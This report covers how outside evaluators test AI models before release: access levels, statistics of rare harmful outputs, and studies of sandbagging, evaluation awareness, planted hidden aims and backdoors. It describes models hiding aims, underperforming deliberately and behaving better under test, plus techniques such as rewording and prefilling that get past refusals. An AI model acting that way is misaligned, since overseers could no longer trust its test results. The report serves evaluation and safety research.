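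Classifier scores help evaluators test the safeguards. An evaluator who attacks a filter from outside learns only whether each attempt got through, so 500 failures could mean that the filter is solid or that the next attempt would have worked. If the server also returns the filter's score for each prompt and reply, the evaluator can see which attempts came close and improve them. The evaluator is then less likely to pass a weak filter because time ran out. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI classifier scores, along with several versions of their filters and details of known vulnerabilities. This information would also help an attacker, so a developer that shares it has to trust the evaluator's security.

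### Fine-tuning and internal values

To fine-tune a model through an API, the evaluator uploads a file of examples, usually prompts paired with the desired replies. The developer's server trains a separate version of the model on them and gives the evaluator a name to use when sending prompts to it. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting missed, which would otherwise be a false negative. It also lets the evaluator see what a customer with the same service could turn the model into.

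Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, so that the evaluator can train on data that a public service might reject. The developer pays for the training and for hosting the fine-tuned model, which may be more dangerous than the original. If the evaluator's training files leak, others could also use them to remove the model's safeguards.

An evaluator can learn more when it has more freedom to choose the training method. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. Most services fix the formula for the loss. An evaluator that can write its own formula can reward or penalise particular behaviour, or freeze part of the model while the rest changes. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also complained that services did not explain their fine-tuning algorithms, which makes it hard to know what to conclude from a failed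 attempt.

An API set up for the deepest access returns values from inside the model. The evaluator sends a text and names a layer, and the server returns that layer's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computed while processing the text. To get gradients, the evaluator must also specify a loss. They show how a small change to each weight would raise or lower that loss, and the server can calculate them without changing the model.

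Evaluators can train a probe, a small program that tries to predict from activations whether, for example, the model is lying. They can also ablate some activations, which means setting them to zero or to their average, to see how the answer changes. Or they can use path patching, which copies activations from one prompt into the processing of another, to find out which part of the model carries a piece of information.

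These methods may reveal a dangerous ability or a hidden aim that no prompt has triggered. They also carry the greatest security risk. Someone who collects enough internal values may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the reconstruction included the weights.

An API can reduce this risk by returning results instead of raw values. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it uses, and can run an ablation without knowing the values it replaces. This is close to Shevlane's idea of uploading an analysis program for the developer to run. Returning results this way requires the developer to build and maintain software that few customers need. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's agreement with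 Goodfire came that autumn.

### Information that no endpoint returns

Even with all of these settings, an evaluator who knows too little about the model can misread the results. Charnock and colleagues list four things a developer can disclose in more or less detail: the training data, how the model will run after release, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards.

Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who lacked information about a model's training and attributed its behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the model had not been trained this way, so the explanation no longer applied. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could make a similar mistake. A model might score low in biology because the developer removed papers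 on pathogens from the training data, or because it could not answer even after training on all of them.

Evaluators also need to see the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the user's text. It may forbid certain subjects, and evaluators who have read it can tell whether a model that fails to answer is following an instruction or lacks the ability. They need to know which tools and permissions the released model will have, since a model that can search the web and run code may do harm that it could not do with text alone.

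Internal test results let evaluators compare their findings with the developer's. At a minimum, the developer can answer yes or no to specific questions. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A fuller disclosure would include methods and margins of error, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts. With transcripts, an evaluator can check whether a reassuring score came from a real limit on the model's abilities, a badly designed test or safeguards that the developer had left on.

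Evaluators can use a simple list of safeguards to see what to attack, and a filter's error rates and the scores that trigger it to see where it is likely to fail.

Each disclosure carries risks. Competitors could copy methods of selecting training data, and test transcripts may contain hazardous details about pathogens or ways to get around a filter. Charnock and colleagues add that people who evaluate several companies' models can accidentally pass on know-how. Developers can reduce these risks by redacting details that do not affect the results, or by showing the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security.

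### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues treat model access, model information and time as three separate aspects of an evaluation. In their classification, black-box access includes different versions of the model, the chain of thought and the option to disable classifiers, because the evaluator still sees only text. Grey-box access covers log-probabilities, control of sampling, classifier scores and ordinary fine-tuning. White-box access includes full use of activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom loss. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

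| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, and classifiers on or off | Adds grey-box tools | Adds white-box tools and direct access to the classifiers |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool and sampling configurations and detailed internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
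| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The authors link the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice, which they read as "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways, and that they could judge current practice only from public information.

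AL1 is demanding even though it is the lowest level. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol included the chain of thought and a version with fewer restrictions, which covers much of the model access that AL1 requires. But AL1 also requires at least four weeks of access, and METR had at most three in the tests whose dates it or the developers have published. A single label can hide this kind of gap, so an evaluator's report is clearer if it gives the level for each of the three aspects. Charnock and colleagues say that a company need not offer the same level on all of them.

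They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. This view has some support, since companies have already provided most of AL2's tools to someone, though seldom all in the same evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", although more of one can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities, for instance, can make up for some lost time because the evaluator needs fewer answers. Their example of the limits is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on a particular input. An evaluator who can only send prompts would have to find the trigger by luck. The researchers expect the search to remain very hard even with the full training data and a description of the model's intended behaviour.

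Log-probabilities reduce the work needed to answer a question that the evaluator could already answer, whereas finding a backdoor may require a different method. Deeper access also often takes more time to use. An evaluator who receives activations for the first time has to build and test tools for analysing them, so a developer that grants white-box access for one week may learn little more than it would from a black-box test.

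## What can be inferred from a model's answers

Most tests before release depend on the model's answers, whatever settings the developer provides. An evaluator scores a few hundred or a few thousand answers and tries to predict what the model would do in millions of future conversations.

### Successes and failures

If a model breaks into a test network, this shows that it can do so with the tools, instructions and starting position it was given. The result is a lower bound on its ability, because it might have achieved more with a better prompt or another attempt. The evaluator still has to check that the success was genuine, which was the difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The result also may not hold under other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that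 it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much outside the tested settings.

A failed test does not set an upper bound on a model's ability in the same way. It shows only that this evaluator's prompts, tools and number of attempts did not bring out the ability. Someone with a better scaffold might later succeed, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which elicitation techniques the evaluator uses. To conclude that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to assume that they tried about as hard to elicit it as a future attacker would.

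The same asymmetry applies to propensities and safeguards. One harmful answer proves that the model can give it, but if testers find none, they still don't know how often it might. Here, though, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

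(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well above about 30 trials.

If an evaluator runs 1,000 trials and sees no harmful events, the upper bound on the rate of such events is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over 10 million uses, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful events. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to 30 events, the evaluator would need a million trials with no harmful events.

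When a behaviour never appears in a small sample, its true rate could still be substantial. METR found no deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but even if it would have recognised every case, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3.7%. For the two failed attempts at each long programming project, the exact 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 78%, so the failures are very weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

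### Many attempts at the same thing

A low success rate per attempt matters less when someone can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they took one answer at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

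| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have inflated the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63% of the requests in that column. Its error rate on Olmo-3-7B must have been well below that, since only 17.9% of the requests landed there. Larger models behind safety classifiers may do much better than these five. Still, the experiment shows that one answer per request reveals little about a model that people can ask repeatedly.

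The formula for repeated attempts applies to one task at a time, and using it on an average score can be badly misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In one setup, an agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. If every task had had that same chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and less than 1% in all five. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% in all five, because it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

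The right way to measure a model's success rate depends on the harm. An attacker who can retry a break-in unnoticed needs only one success, so the right measure is the chance of succeeding at least once. If the first mistake would expose the attack, the success rate for a single attempt is closer to the risk.

### When trials do not resemble use

These calculations assume that the test trials are like a random draw from real use. In practice they rarely are.

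Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer less than once in a million times when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% of the time when asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". Even a thousand harmless answers to the first wording would not have revealed the risk from the second. The second was the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, so most changed the risk less, but someone who wants the answer can keep rewording the request until they find one like it.

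Test questions can be too closely related to count as separate trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this tripled the margin of error.

Real users also hold long conversations and connect the model to tools. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing a whole system instead of a model, and then several agents together, adds sources of variance at each step.

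One remedy is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They argue that most tests before release provide little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, partly because the prompts are unrepresentative and easy to recognise as tests. A post with the same title reports that, in their study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 92% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

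Outside evaluators generally can't see those conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in private ChatGPT data. By the rule of three, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

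For three of the models, the estimates were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. Hiding the models' reasoning from the automated judge made the estimates only slightly worse overall, but much worse for cases where a model concealed its uncertainty. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents than for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work people now give to agents.

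The result is encouraging for evaluators with ordinary API access, because the method needs only prompts and replies. But the researchers work at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the private data, even with a copy of the weights, because the missing information is about the users.

### What log-probabilities remove

A benchmark score is uncertain for two reasons. The evaluator could have picked an easier or harder set of tasks, and the model might have answered the same tasks differently on another day. Miller separates the two:

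SE² = (V + S) / n

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the evaluator would get from an unlimited supply of similar tasks and answers. V is the variance in success probability across tasks, S is the average variance from sampling a single answer, and n is the number of tasks.

For example, a model might have a 0.9 chance of solving each of 100 tasks in a test and a 0.1 chance of solving each of the other 100, so its expected score is 50%. Every success probability is 0.4 away from the average, so their variance, V, is 0.4², or 0.16. The sampling variance of one answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both kinds of task. The two variances add up to 0.25, so the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.25/200, or 3.5 percentage points.

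If the API returns log-probabilities, the evaluator can record 0.9 or 0.1 for each task instead of a single pass or fail. S disappears, and the standard error falls to the square root of 0.16/200, or 2.8 points. Averaging several answers to each task gets close to the same result, but takes more requests:

| How the evaluator scores each task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 3.5 points |
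| Average of 5 sampled answers | 3.0 points |
| Average of 10 sampled answers | 2.9 points |
| Probability of the correct answer | 2.8 points |

With one sampled answer per task, the evaluator would need about 313 tasks to match the bottom row. The remaining 2.8 points come from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks can reduce them.

The improvement can be larger when the evaluator compares two models, such as an early and a late checkpoint, on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. If the evaluator treats the two models' scores as unrelated, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the evaluator compares the models question by question and averages out the sampling noise, a difference of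 between 2 and 4 points is enough.

Log-probabilities save the most work when the answer is rare. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a particular harmful token, an evaluator needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An API that returns that token's probability can reveal the risk in a single request.

### Why this hardly helps with agents

In a multiple-choice test, one token can be the whole answer, so the probability of the correct token is the probability of success. If the model reasons first, that probability depends on the reasoning it has written. To find the overall chance of success, the evaluator would have to add up the results for every line of reasoning the model might have produced.

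Estimating the total probability that a model will complete a task is even harder for agents, because their actions also change what they see next. If a model gives every token in a 1,000-token run a probability of 99%, the whole run has a probability of about 0.004%. Countless other runs might also complete the task, so knowing the probability of one successful run is almost no help in estimating the total.

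Bjarnason and colleagues traced how such runs diverge. In one pair, an agent trying to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, wrote the same first 93 tokens in both runs. In one run it then decided to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other it decided to check the source code, searched a whole directory and solved the task. Across pairs, the median point at which two runs first differed was within the first 1% of tokens.

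Both Django runs used a temperature of zero. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a model's answer even at this setting, which in theory always gives the same one. Evaluators who choose zero to get steadier results can also underestimate a model's ability. One agent's average score fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

The remaining option is to run the agent again. Across the study's setups, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With typical noise, an evaluator would need about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent to reliably detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

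Some tasks give noisier results than others. *AgentLens* (2026), another test of coding agents, repeated one setup five times. The agent passed 15 of 32 test points every time and failed one every time, while the other 16 varied. An evaluator who is short of time can run every task a few times, then repeat only those with mixed results. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another.

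### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A model may refuse all 1,000 test prompts and still be much more likely to answer some of them than others. The rule of three doesn't account for these differences, because it uses only the fact that the model answered none of the prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the probability that the model would have answered each one.

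The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They estimate it for each test prompt, either from the log-probabilities of a chosen harmful answer or by sampling many answers. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. If the highest scores follow a common statistical pattern called a Gumbel tail, they lie close to a straight line:

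log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line to a larger n.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one of those has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p (using natural logarithms) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5 for a tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, even though none of the 1,000 test prompts would have looked alarming.

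For the main experiment, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the combinations of sizes and models they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities.

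An error of a factor of ten is large, but it still allows a risk of one in a million to be distinguished from one in a thousand. The main weakness is that most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, while a model can give the same instructions in many different words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled complete answers and a search for a telltale keyword. Its predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

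The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. They were tested only on jumps of up to three orders of magnitude, but an evaluator who goes from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses needs six. The small and large sets of prompts were also drawn from the same source, while an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal is drawing from a different one.

### Which of these limits the weights would remove

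An evaluator with the weights could compute every log-probability without asking the developer, and could sample as much as the budget allowed, without rate limits. The weights also allow a faster way to measure rare answers. Angell and colleagues shift a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

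Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and each is 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original. Each then counts as one thousandth of an answer, so the estimate for the original is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who took 500 samples from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

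This is an advantage of deeper access, though the evaluator may not need a copy of the model. A developer could run the unsafe version on its own servers and return the answers with both sets of probabilities. The researchers also suggest that evaluators using future methods might only need to write the start of the model's answer and see its scores for the next token.

Other limits would remain. An automated judge makes the same mistakes wherever the model runs. The estimate still covers only the prompts the evaluator thought to include. The method was tested on single questions to models that do not reason before answering, and a proposed extension to longer conversations requires simulating the user's responses. Forecasts from a small sample would be just as sensitive to the ten highest scores and to changes in what people ask. Long agent tasks would still need repeated runs, and the evaluator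 would have to pay for the computers.

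## Hidden abilities, hidden aims and models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently during a test, an evaluator could collect a million harmless answers and still be wrong about how it will behave after release. The model might deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which evaluators call sandbagging, or hide an aim when asked about it. Both problems get worse if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing it. Some researchers therefore want to examine the numerical values inside the model as well as its answers.

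### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they choose prompts that seem relevant and miss faults, such as backdoors, that only unusual prompts trigger.

It is also hard to tell from a model's answers what caused them. A model's explanation of an answer often does not match how the model reached that answer, and an evaluator who sees only the finished product cannot study the model separately from the filters around it.

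Internal values offer other kinds of evidence. Gradients show which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, so the evaluator has to guess less. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed. Activations may show what information a model has about its user. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to users' political views. Comparing its answers to conservatives and liberals can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. If a classifier can't predict a user's politics from the activations, that is stronger evidence that the model does not pander.

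"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that white-box access, together with information about training and deployment, allows much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Developers can allow this scrutiny without handing over the weights because, according to the paper, an evaluator who can run any analysis on the developer's servers can use every technique except copying the model.

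Some of the premises have weakened since 2024. Developers can now switch off the filters for an evaluator's account and offer fine-tuning through an API. Casper and colleagues also conceded that prompts written by people were among the most effective attacks on language models, and that attacks built with the gradients of an open model often worked on closed ones. The premise about the number of inputs still holds. Researchers still dispute whether current tools for reading internal values find faults that prompts miss.

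*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum for any audit. They work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat, and the paper describes their results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the model can recognise a test, because it could then behave differently during the test than in practice.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

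The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to search the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose system cards report such remarks. The remarks alone do not show that awareness changes how a model behaves.

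Apollo tested this in a joint project with OpenAI by editing the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Removing remarks about a test raised the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that the model hides) from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the edits were made on different sets of cases. o3 behaved worse when its reasoning did not mention a test, so an ordinary test would probably have made it look better than it was.

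Apollo stresses that standard black-box access does not allow this experiment. But because the model's reasoning is text, a developer could let evaluators edit it through an API without showing them any activations.

A model's awareness of being tested is harder to measure when the model does not state it. Anthropic looked for unstated awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. According to Apollo, Anthropic found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. With a newer translation tool, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time even though the model never mentioned a test. These rates are estimates, because nobody can independently check whether the model suspected a test, and a tool might react to something else in the text.

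Anthropic has also tried steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs to alter its behaviour. It suppressed the patterns connected with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere.

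One explanation is that ordinary tests underestimate how often Opus 4.6 would help with misuse. Another, offered by Anthropic, is that the model recognises misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, in which case the same suspicion would protect it in real use. The steering was also incomplete because, according to thezvi, it made the model say less about being in a test but did not much reduce its unspoken awareness.

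### Apollo's missing assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI models, so evaluation awareness affects its work more than most. Apollo tested Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026, but gave no formal assessment. According to thezvi's summary of the system card, Apollo saw so much stated evaluation awareness that it did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment.

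The two reasons are connected. Good behaviour could mean that the model had no tendency to deceive or that it had noticed the test, and telling these apart would have taken new experiments and therefore more time. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, attributes the outcome to awareness alone and says Apollo could not produce meaningful results. This leaves out the lack of time, which Anthropic could have fixed most easily because it didn't need to give Apollo deeper access to do so.

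Anthropic drew on more evidence for its own conclusions. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists the company's claim that simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of internal and pilot use, and external tests had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this assessment. An outsider with ten days of API access could not independently support the second claim, because it relies on methods and records that only the developer has.

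Even Anthropic's own checks for sandbagging had gaps. It took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained versions of the model, as well as the final version and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened the transcripts, and a researcher read the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging but wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected".

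### What Apollo asked for

In its May 2026 statement, published with the auditing institute AVERI, Apollo argues that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them, and that more capable models will probably be better at concealing this. Safety training may also stop a model from expressing a bad aim without removing it. Harmless answers and reasoning would then be weak evidence that the model is safe, so Apollo recommends that evaluators examine activations, which it considers harder to disguise through training.

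At a minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It wants them to get activations by default wherever they might reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions tests. If a developer steered the model to suppress evaluation awareness during internal testing, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also wants them to get whatever access the developer's internal testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

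The request for equal access is the most persuasive part. If Anthropic thought it needed steering to interpret its own results, outsiders probably need it to interpret theirs.

Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That assumption may be a sensible precaution for tests of deception, but the measured rates of awareness do not establish it. Awareness also matters much less when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, since the success counts whether or not the model knew about the test. Apollo offers no experiment to support its view that activations are harder to disguise. Researchers have tested that view indirectly by planting faults in models and asking others to find them.

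### Anthropic's planted aim

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The training documents described about 50 supposed flaws. For example, the model learned to put chocolate into recipes where it did not belong and to recommend films at the end of unrelated answers.

Four teams of researchers who did not know the aim then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth had only API access and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

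The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, so this result supports Casper and colleagues less strongly than it appears to. Any of the other teams might have won by searching the training data, which a developer can share without sharing the weights.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt by AI agents at the same game. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

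Unusual ways of sampling also revealed the aim. One is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since it may have learned to keep the aim secret only when writing as itself. Another is to have it complete a text that describes "the assistant" from outside. In the original model, the first method exposed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. For a 95% chance of at least one clue, an evaluator would need about 250 samples with the first method and 25 with the second. The evaluator still has to recognise the clue, and the API has to accept text outside the normal chat format.

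Training a model more thoroughly to conceal its aim can make this method fail. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025) built a similar model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist attempts to extract its aim. After this training, both kinds of sampling almost never worked in 100 tries each. An automated attacker also failed, even when the researchers told the attacker what the secret aim was.

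They did find a trace inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when the model exploited many of the flaws, such as by adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. A team without that knowledge might have ignored the feature, because in the original Llama model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. The researchers were unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

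### AISI's hidden abilities

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, planted a weakness in models instead of an aim. A red team at AISI prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to identify those two without wrongly flagging the other three.

The red team made both sandbaggers by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a "password". Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles. Oak's password was a change in the indentation of its tool descriptions. The red team also gave Oak and two of the honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to raise false alarms.

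The blue team had the weights throughout, so no team in the game was limited to an API. But in the first phase, the rules barred it from training the models or using gradients, and it relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, which an API also allows. It spent up to 160 person-hours on this phase and up to 80 on a second phase with training. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each of the other models.

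| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues note that the team probably exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded certainty, so the percentages are less informative than the ranking.

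The blue team found no suspicious behaviour in Cedar's transcripts because its mistakes were the kind that a weaker model makes. Better prompts raised Cedar's scores less than those of Yew, which had no hidden abilities. Log-probabilities would probably not have exposed Cedar either, since the red team had trained it to copy the smaller model's probabilities as well as its words.

Probes for deception flagged Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives and so raised false alarms about Baobab. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to change its verdict. This is limited evidence against Apollo's hope for activations, since the red team had made the probes give misleading results by changing how the models wrote, without training against the probes themselves.

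The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task. This raised Cedar's scores above the level its password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

Fine-tuning worked better for removing sandbagging than for proving it. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions even though it had not been sandbagging, and the blue team still suspected it. This may not matter much for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do at its best, rather than why it did worse before.

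An evaluator could use this method through an API that offers fine-tuning, but would need a correct solution to train on. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model. For the most capable model, people would have to write the solutions, which may be impossible for the hardest tasks. Training on other tasks helped against Cedar's broad sandbagging but not against selective sandbagging like Oak's.

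Simpler sandbaggers were easier to catch. In a 40-hour trial game, the red team trained models on examples written under instructions to underperform. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and became moderately suspicious of the other. It accused no honest models.

### Prompts that beat internal tools

Two further studies compared the methods directly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an instruction encoded in its prompt, and the third's secret was whether its user was male or female. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using different tools.

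The best tool was prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. When the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender, prefilling and sampling the user's turn exposed it more than 90% of the time. Tools that read activations also beat simple questioning in those two cases, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without processing the secret, so its activations may not reveal it. Almost nothing worked on the secret word at first, but asking for it in another language while prefilling the answer improved the results.

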